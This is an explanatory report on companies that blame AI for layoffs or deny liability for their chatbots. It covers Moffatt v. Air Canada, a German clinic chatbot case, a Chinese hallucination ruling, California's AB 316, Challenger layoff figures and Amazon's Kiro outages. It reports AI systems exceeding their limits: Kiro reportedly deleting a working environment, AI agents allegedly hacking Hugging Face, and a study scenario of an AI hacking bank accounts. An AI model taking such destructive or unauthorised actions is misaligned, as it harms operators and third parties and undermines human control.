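# Companies that blame AI for their own decisions or disown the harm their AI does

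## What these claims say and what would make them false

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to avoid blame in two ways. Some say AI caused a decision that managers made for other reasons, most often job cuts. Typically, a firm dismisses several hundred office workers and announces that AI has made their jobs unnecessary. Other companies give customers or staff an AI system to use and then deny responsibility for what it said or did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information from the chatbot on its own website.

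The employer emphasizes the software's role as much as possible, while the airline treats the software as a separate party. In both cases, people at the company made a choice, either to cut jobs or to deploy the software. Whether they are honest in blaming the software depends on exactly what they claim about it.

### Three claims, and the gap between cause and responsibility

A company that says "AI is why we did this" is claiming that AI caused its decision. The claim is false if the company would have made the same decision without AI.

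A company disowns what its AI system said or did when it denies that it must answer for it. A company that says "The AI did it, so we do not answer for it" draws a conclusion about duty from a statement about cause. The conclusion can be wrong even if the statement is true.

Saying "the AI was not the cause" is another way to disown harm, and companies tend to say it after someone has been harmed. They point to something else, such as reckless use by the customer. The claim is false if the harm would not have happened without the system's output. It can be false even if the customer was reckless, because one harm can have several causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gives the example of two American teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. Their families sued the companies behind the chatbots,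 but one could also count parental oversight and the work of child-protection authorities among the causes.

A cause is what brought an outcome about, while responsibility concerns who must answer for it. Lawyers usually test cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act in question. Factual causation alone generally isn't enough for negligence in American law, which also requires a duty, a breach of it, a close enough connection to the injury, and damage (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*).

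A company can also be responsible for what somebody else did. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault. The employee's free choice did not excuse the employer. An AI system is even less able to take the blame, since it is not a legal person, cannot be a defendant and has no money. If neither its developer (the company that built it) nor its deployer (the company that put it to use) is liable for its errors, the people harmed bear the loss.

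### The counterfactual test for layoffs

A claim that AI caused job cuts is false if the same jobs would have gone at the same time without AI. This has to be checked job by job, because an announcement can be partly true. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University gave Quartz (2026) an example of an honest statement: of 500 positions eliminated, about 150 go because software has automated certain back-office functions, and 350 because of market conditions and a change of strategy. A chief executive who blamed AI for all 500 cuts would be right in about 150 cases. If AI let a firm close a department now that it would have closed in two years anyway, AI explains why the closure came early, but not why the department closed.

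The "but for" test is known to fail when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose software has taken over a team's work and the firm has also lost the client the team served. Either would have been enough to end the jobs, so the test implies that neither was the cause. In fact, the firm had two sufficient reasons, and if it mentions only AI, it has left one out.

Four kinds of job cut come up repeatedly.

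A firm may say it cut jobs because AI already does the work. The claim is true if, for example, a system now processes the invoices that clerks used to process, and the firm would still employ those clerks without it. Outsiders can partly check this by finding out whether the system exists, whether the work still gets done, and whether the firm has quietly hired replacements or sent the work to a contractor.

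Some managers dismiss people now because they expect AI to do the work soon. Citing research by the consultancy Forrester, Scott Dylan, founder of the investment firm NexaTech Ventures, told Quartz that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature system ready to fill the roles. If the managers sincerely hold this expectation, AI did cause the cuts, but only through a forecast about what it will do. A statement that AI *has* replaced the workers is still false.

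*Cuts that free money for AI spending.* Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, reports that some US public companies began laying off employees to free up capital before they invested in AI. Fortune (2026) described Amazon as looking for savings wherever it could while planning more than $200 billion in capital spending for the year, up 60%. Here AI is a reason for the cuts because the company needs money to spend on it, not because it does the work of the people who were laid off.

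*Cuts unrelated to AI.* A firm may cut jobs because it hired too many people, lost a contract or misjudged demand. Dylan's example is the 30,000 jobs that the parcel company UPS cut as it wound down its business with Amazon. If UPS had named AI as the reason, the claim would have failed the test outright.

If AI washing means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that the company would have made without AI, only the cuts unrelated to AI are indisputably AI washing. People disagree about cuts made in expectation of AI and cuts made to fund it, mostly, it seems, because "without AI" can be read in two ways. If it means only without working AI systems, both kinds of cut would still have happened, so naming AI looks like washing. If it also means without the forecasts and the investment boom, neither would have happened, so naming AI is accurate. The second reading fits the definition better.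 Even then, a company that says AI "replaced" 500 workers could still be misleading people, since most will picture software doing the work of 500 workers.

### Two senses of "AI washing"

The layoff sense of the term is recent. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) gives "redundancy washing" as another name for it. The older sense means overstating how much AI a product or business uses. Both senses borrow from "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a company's environmental record. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, sorts the older kind into types, which range from claiming AI where there is none, to calling a service fully autonomous when people do part of the work, to publishing an ethics pledge with no policy or audit to support it.

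Two American settlements show the product sense in its simplest form. On March 18, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia had told clients and the public that it fed client data into AI and machine learning to choose investments, but it did not have that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

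The two senses need different evidence. Refuting a product claim requires showing that the AI is missing or does less than the company said. A layoff claim is much harder to refute, because the evidence has to show what the company would have done without AI. Such a claim can be false even if the company's AI is excellent. The two senses overlap when an employer says that AI now does the work of departed staff, since this is also a product claim that the employer has AI able to do that work.

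### Moral crumple zones and agency laundering

Two ideas from the ethics of technology describe where blame goes when software stands between a decision and its result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. Her term describes how "responsibility for an action may be misattributed to a human actor" who had little control over the automated system. It comes from cars, whose front ends crumple to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technological system is protected. A call-centre worker would be in that position if managers disciplined them for missing a chatbot's mistakes when they had hundreds of conversations to watch at once.

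Agency laundering moves blame the other way, from people to the machine. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham define it in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) as obscuring one's moral responsibility by using a technology or process to take some action, and letting it keep others from demanding an account of bad results. Their examples include algorithms that rate schoolteachers and risk scores in criminal sentencing. "The AI did it, so we do not answer for it" fits this definition closely. AI washing of layoffs fits it less well, because in the clearest cases the company used no technology and only said it had.

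### Does blaming a machine work?

In experiments from before the current chatbots, people judged a company somewhat less harshly when an algorithm, rather than employees, had made a harmful mistake (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021, *When Algorithms Fail*). In a preliminary study with 403 people, readers rated an investment firm that had lost its customers' money 4.55 on a seven-point scale when an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when a manager was. The ratings did not differ significantly when nothing had gone wrong. In another study, 157 people could give up to 150 cents of their pay to a charity through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

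The effect was moderate at most. In a study of 251 people that used a real recall of Fiat Chrysler cars, the ratings were 4.59 and 4.17. Across the attitude studies, the gap was roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people think an algorithm is less able to intend and act than a person, so they blame it less and extend some of that leniency to the brand.

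If that is right, people should be less lenient the more the software seems like a person, and they were. The table shows average brand ratings after an error in four of Srinivasan and Abi's studies.

| Setting and what changed | Plain algorithm | More humanlike version | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment program; given the name "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter timeline; described as machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
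| Fashion stylist; interacts with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 (no interaction), 3.48 (interaction) |
| University admissions; judges personality instead of test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 (scores), 4.28 (personality) |

When the algorithm had a name, used machine learning or interacted with people, companies were no longer judged less harshly for its errors than for human ones. In the admissions study, people even thought worse of a university whose algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than of one whose staff had. A present-day customer-service chatbot learns from data, converses, and often has a name. Based on these results, a company should expect little leniency for the chatbot's errors, though nobody in 2021 tested a system with all of those features at once.

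Newer experiments measure more directly whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado told participants about a user who asks an AI system to make money, after which the system hacks bank accounts on its own initiative. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A different group, told that the user had ordered the hacking, rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as strong a cause as the AI, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI barely changed. So people can blame a machine heavily without excusing the company that made it. However, participants were told that the developer had skipped the tests, and real disputes are often about whether a developer was negligent.

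Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI's share of the fault once they learn that it cannot bear any. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deletes a firm's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked for a new division of the fault. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants had started with the same division: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35%, AI 15%. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another spread it in proportion, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. On a loss of $100,000, under a rule that deducts the victim's own share, the third juror's change would cost the victim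 $15,000.

In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors who only raised everyone else's share in proportion. Excluding them leaves 27%, which is the better measure of how many jurors favoured the deployer. They are a minority of the minority who blamed the AI, but this means blaming the AI can cost the injured person money.

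Wording alone may matter less than the "Charles" result suggests. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 people rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, before and after reading articles about AI. Describing AI in humanlike terms made little or no difference to the rankings. But these were background articles, whereas Srinivasan and Abi named the program that had failed.

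Most of these studies told participants who was at fault instead of having a company make the excuse. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In it, 586 Americans saw a news story about a fictitious airline's chatbot failure, then a statement in which the airline blamed its customers. When the statement expressed no sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news story had also blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed the airline, the chatbot or the developer. When the statement expressed sympathy, the average was about 4.3 whichever party the story had blamed. Denying fault therefore did less damage when the airline also expressed sympathy. No version of the statement included an apology, so it is unknown whether a sympathetic denial did less damage than an apology would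 have.

The nearest evidence on layoffs is observational. Ma and colleagues analysed employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that workers' comments about AI turned sharply more negative when companies announced AI layoffs. We can't tell from this change whether those workers believed the explanation and feared for their own jobs, or disbelieved it and resented it.

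## Air Canada's chatbot and later disputes over who answers for an AI

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced rates for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could still get the lower rate if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not consider requests made after the trip.

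Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for the flight out and, a few days later, $845.38 for the flight home. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for a partial refund on November 17, within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. But the representative also pointed to the link, and the two sides could not agree. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on February 14, 2024.

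Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal theory. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses by it. A claimant has to prove five things, and Rivers found that Moffatt had proved them all:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a business serving a consumer.
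2. The information was misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
3. Air Canada had been negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline said Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another.
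4. Moffatt relied on the answer, and reasonably so.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The third finding has little support. Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the web page. If a wrong answer is enough to prove negligence, a company is liable for nearly every wrong answer that costs a customer money.

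Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. (The fare components in the decision actually add up to a loss of $670.88, because the tribunal's totals slip by $10 in two places.)

### What Air Canada argued

The best-known version of Air Canada's defence is Rivers's paraphrase of it. In paragraph 27 of the decision, Rivers records the airline's argument that it is not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and notes that the airline did not explain why. Rivers then writes that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Journalists often reported this phrase as a quotation from the airline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reprinted one such article as an example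 of a company blaming its AI.

The argument that Rivers recorded was broader than the famous one because human employees are also agents and representatives. It would have freed Air Canada from liability for wrong information from its call-centre staff, although employers are usually liable for their employees' wrongs. The wording resembles an exclusion clause in a transport contract and may have come from the airline's tariff, which sets the terms on which it carries passengers. Air Canada relied on the tariff but never submitted the relevant part as evidence, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The case would at least have been harder to decide if Air Canada had submitted it.

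Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and courts need not follow its decisions. Rivers decided the case on written submissions from an unrepresented claimant and an employee representing the airline. Nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was. It may have run on a fixed script, in which case someone at the airline or its supplier had presumably written the wrong answer. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called the decision an "incremental development" of the law on pre-programmed tools. The decision did not settle what happens when a company shows that its system generated an answer that nobody had written.

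### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm had to answer that question. Two doctors known to the German public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Neither is a *Facharzt*, or specialist, a title that German doctors earn through further training and an examination. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In answer to two further questions, it credited them with two more specialist titles, neither of which exists.

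The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case and has published the judgment, sent Aesthetify a warning. The company switched the chatbot off, then had it instructed to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt*. It conceded that the answers were wrong, but would not sign an undertaking or pay the association's costs of €260.

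In court, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The company said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, bad training data or a missing safeguard had caused the answers. It also said it could not have foreseen the problem, because an outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no such error. Finally, it argued that customers know AI makes mistakes.

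The court rejected all of these arguments on May 12, 2026. It reasoned that even if Aesthetify did not control individual answers, the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could set limits on it, as the quick repair had shown. The judges compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from users' answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed that program's output to the business behind it, even though no person decided on each contract. The judges found that Aesthetify's chatbot was likewise a technical means of talking to customers, not a third party, so the company itself had broken the law against misleading advertising.

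The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules for businesses that merely enable someone else's breach, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could have installed its filter before launch. As for what customers know about AI, the court thought that many trust a machine's answer more than a person's, since Aesthetify would otherwise hardly have put a chatbot on its website.

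The court ordered the company to pay the €260 and to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false statements that users provoke with leading questions. According to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

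### A general-purpose assistant in China

The developer won a Chinese case that had some of the same features. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chat app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, its reply repeated that the campus existed and included a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if this was wrong. After Liang entered the university's official admissions information, the app's reply contained a correction and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he then sued for 9,999 yuan.

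The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The judgment is unpublished, but *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报, sets out its reasoning. The court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own or act as the developer's agent. The developer had not used the app to convey such a promise and had never indicated that it would be bound by the app's output. The court also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a promise that a program had produced at random.

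The court asked whether the developer was at fault for the invented campus, and declined to apply the no-fault rule for defective products. It found no fault. The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and it used common techniques for improving accuracy, such as having the system look up documents before answering. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply to the university, but offered no evidence.

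### Do the rulings conflict?

The results are compatible, and they differ largely because the systems had different purposes. Air Canada knew its own refund rule, and Aesthetify knew its doctors' qualifications. Each could predict customers' questions and check the answers. A general-purpose assistant gets questions about everything, and the Hangzhou court thought it technically unrealistic to expect its developer to check every answer, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court also said that services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards, so a Chinese clinic in Aesthetify's position might well have lost.

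This distinction does not fully explain the 100,000 yuan, because the app was promising that its own developer would pay, just as Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own obligations. But Air Canada had put its chatbot on the website to answer customers' questions, and fares are an obvious thing to ask an airline about. Few people would expect to learn a developer's compensation policy from its chat app during an argument about a campus. The legal questions also differed, because Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's answer rather than enforcing it as a promise, while Liang wanted compensation without showing that he had lost anything.

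The courts disagree about how much users should distrust a chatbot. In Hangzhou, warnings that the AI might be wrong helped clear the developer. The Hamm court refused to assume that customers discount what a chatbot tells them, although Aesthetify seems to have relied on general knowledge about AI rather than a warning of its own. The courts also differ on fault, which the Hangzhou court required. The Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct and considered what the company should have foreseen only as a fallback. The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend towards effectively strict liability for what companies' chatbots tell website visitors.

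A harder case would arise if a general-purpose assistant misstated its own developer's refund terms to a paying customer, who then lost money. The developer would probably be liable under the Canadian and German reasoning, but might avoid liability under the Chinese reasoning if its warnings were prominent enough.

### The defence that California abolished

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, before the state's courts had decided such a case. Since January 1, 2026, the section has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

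Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately describes its ban on the autonomy defence as "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that defence, and its analysis presents the bill as preserving the existing principle that people are responsible for the harm their tools do. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

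Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even where it bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. If a shop's chatbot recommends a cleaning product for marble and the product ruins a customer's table, the shop cannot argue that the chatbot came up with the advice by itself, but it can still argue that the table was already damaged, that no careful shop could have foreseen such an answer, or that the customer ignored the warning on the bottle.

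The last of these arguments can leave the injured person bearing part of the loss. The statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", and an AI system is presumably neither, so the shop could not assign a share of the fault to the chatbot. It could still try to assign a share to the customer or the chatbot's supplier. Some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did much the same when they learned that an AI cannot bear fault.

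The barred argument that "the AI acted on its own" is most likely to return as a claim about foreseeability, that "nobody could have known what the AI would do." This second argument is not barred, though it also relies on the system being unpredictable. Whether it succeeds will depend on how precisely a court describes what the company should have foreseen. Hardly anyone could predict a particular false sentence, but it is easy to predict that a chatbot will sometimes invent an answer to a common question. The Hamm court took the broader view. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026.

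Foreseeability is also central to a suit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). AB 316 creates no claim of its own and would matter only if OpenAI argued that its agents had acted autonomously.

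### Amazon's Kiro and the claim that AI was not the cause

Amazon has disowned harm the other way, by denying that its AI caused it. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The main one, in December 2025, involved Kiro, a tool that can make changes to computer systems by itself. Amazon published a rebuttal. The table compares the newspaper's account, as GeekWire summarises it, with what Amazon has said.

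| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to an AWS system | A brief, "extremely limited" event that affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| What the AI did | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | It was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved |
| Cause | Amazon's own AI tool, which engineers had left to work without human intervention | "User error", namely misconfigured access controls |
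| Second outage | AI tools were involved in another recent disruption | No second event affected AWS; the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon |

Amazon and the newspaper agree that an outage happened and that engineers were using AI tools at the time. Amazon says that access permissions were too broad, and nobody seems to dispute it. They disagree about whether the AI caused the outage and whether there was a second one at AWS. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Amazon has the system logs, but it also sells tools like Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a reason to protect their reputation.

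By calling the outage "user error, not AI", Amazon assumes that it had only one cause. On the Financial Times's account, somebody gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro used that access to delete a working system. The outage would not have happened without both. Amazon is right that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all, but this shows only that such an outage could happen without AI. To show that AI was not a cause of this one, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer working by hand would also have deleted the environment that day, and its statement gives no such evidence.

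Amazon is responsible whether the tool or an employee caused the outage, because the engineers, the permissions and the tool were all its own. Calling the outage "user error" mainly moves blame from the product to an employee, who may then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The label could matter more to Amazon's customers, because if Kiro deleted a customer's system in the same way, the "user" at fault would be the customer.

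A similar exchange followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that someone later deleted the reference to AI. Amazon replied that none of the recent outages involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that outage, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI". But the engineer, like Moffatt, had followed an AI tool's wrong advice, and it would be strange to call Moffatt's loss unrelated to the chatbot.

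## Why companies name AI when they cut jobs, and why many doubt them

Most figures on how often American employers blame AI for job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm also publishes a monthly report on announced job cuts, and since 2023 it has included AI among the reasons it tracks.

### What Challenger counts

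According to CFO Dive, Challenger's researchers collect announcements of job cuts from public statements, government filings and similar sources, and sort the cuts by the reason the employer gave. The AI total therefore counts announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, whether or not AI was the true reason.

The count also combines cuts planned for the near future with cuts planned for years away, as CME Group warns. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced more cuts that month than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more than any other state. Many of the jobs in November's total probably still exist.

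In 2025 employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts and named AI as the reason for 54,836 of them, or 4.5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). They blamed tariffs for 7,908. From January to November 2026 they announced 692,510 cuts, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that employers attributed 142,393 of these, or 21%, to AI. This is consistent with Challenger's earlier count of 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to 2025, because the two figures add up to the 214,218 that CFi.CN reports for 2023 through November 2026.

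The numbers swung widely within each year. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 and for August to October 2026 are the totals minus the other periods. The July figures come from Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 744,308 | 75 | 0.01% |
| July–December 2025 | 462,066 | 54,761 | 12% |
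| January–June 2026 | 443,604 | 101,743 | 23% |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Part of the rise in job cuts attributed to AI is probably relabeling. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology, mostly to a "technological update". Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, suspected that some of these were really AI cuts. A year later, the "technological update" category had shrunk to 1,353 cuts, according to the firm's *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026). Together, the two categories grew about fivefold between the two half-years, which is a large increase but far smaller than the rise from 75 to 101,743 in cuts attributed to AI alone.

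AI-attributed job cuts are few compared with all American layoffs. They averaged about 12,900 a month from January to November 2026, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 1.567 million layoffs and discharges in October (Carter, *Job Market*, 2026). That average is 0.8% of October's total, or about one layoff in 120. Even the 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May, the highest month of the year, would be only 2.5% of October's total.

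This comparison is rough because the Bureau estimates actual job losses at employers of every size, while Challenger counts planned cuts. Challenger's total for all reasons is only about 4% of the Bureau's figure. AI may have eliminated jobs at thousands of small firms that announced nothing. So the 0.8% measures how much employers publicly blame on AI, and AI's real effect could be larger or smaller.

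### The case against believing them

Sceptics argue that firms gain by blaming AI, that many have no AI able to do the work, and that ordinary business problems explain the cuts.

The research firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real reason was something like past overhiring, as Rogelberg reports in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (2026). Martha Gimbel, director of the Yale Budget Lab, says no chief executive wants to tell shareholders that the company misjudged the economy, and that it is much easier to talk about a fast-changing world. She also thinks some firms avoid blaming tariffs for fear of political trouble, according to HCAMag's *US firms accused of 'AI-washing' job cuts*. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute believes companies announced many of the cuts to "impress"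 investors. The announcements are also aimed at employees, since blaming AI may push those who remain to start using it, as Brady reports in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (2026).

All this gives companies a motive to name AI, but that doesn't make their statements false. A company whose software really had taken over the work would have the same motive.

The claim that firms lack working AI would be more damaging, if true. JP Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, described chief executives who know little about AI and decide to lay off 20% to 30% of their staff and "backfill them with AI". Gownder said that without a mature system in place, replacing a person could take 18 to 24 months, "if it even works". But Gownder was speaking in early 2026, and the argument gets weaker as AI systems improve.

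Even then it did not apply to every job. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI agents had let it cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. Fabian Stephany, also of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks AI is often a convenient excuse but found this case plausible because customer support is close to what current AI can do. HP openly relied on a forecast when its chief executive told investors in November 2025 that AI could allow the company to cut 6,000 positions "in the next years". Gownder's objection shows that such a plan is risky, but it does not show that AI is a pretext for it.

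Among ordinary business problems, Gownder points to the pandemic hiring boom, when interest rates were low and companies competed hard for staff. Andy Challenger, whose firm's figures the debate relies on, attributes the technology industry's 2025 job losses to both AI and overhiring, which seems more realistic than choosing one.

Sceptics often point out that employers blame far more job cuts on AI than on tariffs. The gap grew in 2026, when employers blamed tariffs for only 331 cuts in the first half of the year. I don't think this shows much, because a manufacturer with higher costs from tariffs could truthfully cite "cost-cutting" or "economic conditions". Employers gave those two reasons for about 335,000 cuts in 2025, and tariff-related cuts could be among those rather than among the cuts blamed on AI.

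Some companies say they are cutting staff to pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that layoffs can offset the cost of AI. She also said that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any job cuts.

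In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said there was "some AI washing" of layoffs that companies would have made anyway, and also some real displacement, as Rogelberg reports in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (2026). Altman did not know the proportions. His remark is weak evidence on either point because OpenAI benefits when people believe that AI can do valuable work, but also has a reason to avoid blame for every layoff.

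### Do investors reward it?

A Financial Times analysis, republished in The Irish Times, found that fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced in the previous year led to a rise in the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, shares in companies that had cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies.

This is evidence against the idea that blaming AI reliably raises a company's share price. The next-day result is weak evidence, since a typical share rises on only about half of all trading days anyway. The 30-day result is more striking, but many of these companies make software, and fear of competition from AI had already driven their shares down. Those shares might have kept falling whatever reason the companies gave for the cuts. A better test would compare these companies with similar ones that cut similar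 numbers of jobs but gave another reason.

The analysis does not rule out that executives were trying to please investors. They had to choose their words before they knew how the market would respond, and the successes were easy to notice. Shares in the payments company Block and the network-equipment maker Cisco rose significantly after the companies announced cuts. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds, which announced a move into AI, rose by about 600%, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. An executive who had watched those shares rise could reasonably have hoped for a similar gain, even if the average company didn't get one.

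### Amazon, Commonwealth Bank, Block and Qantas

Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In an October memo, Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that Amazon needed "to be organized more leanly". Days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors on a call that the reason for the cuts was culture, and that neither money nor AI was really behind them, at least for now. He argued that Amazon had grown quickly and ended up with too many layers of management. The company said the January cuts were also meant to reduce bureaucracy.

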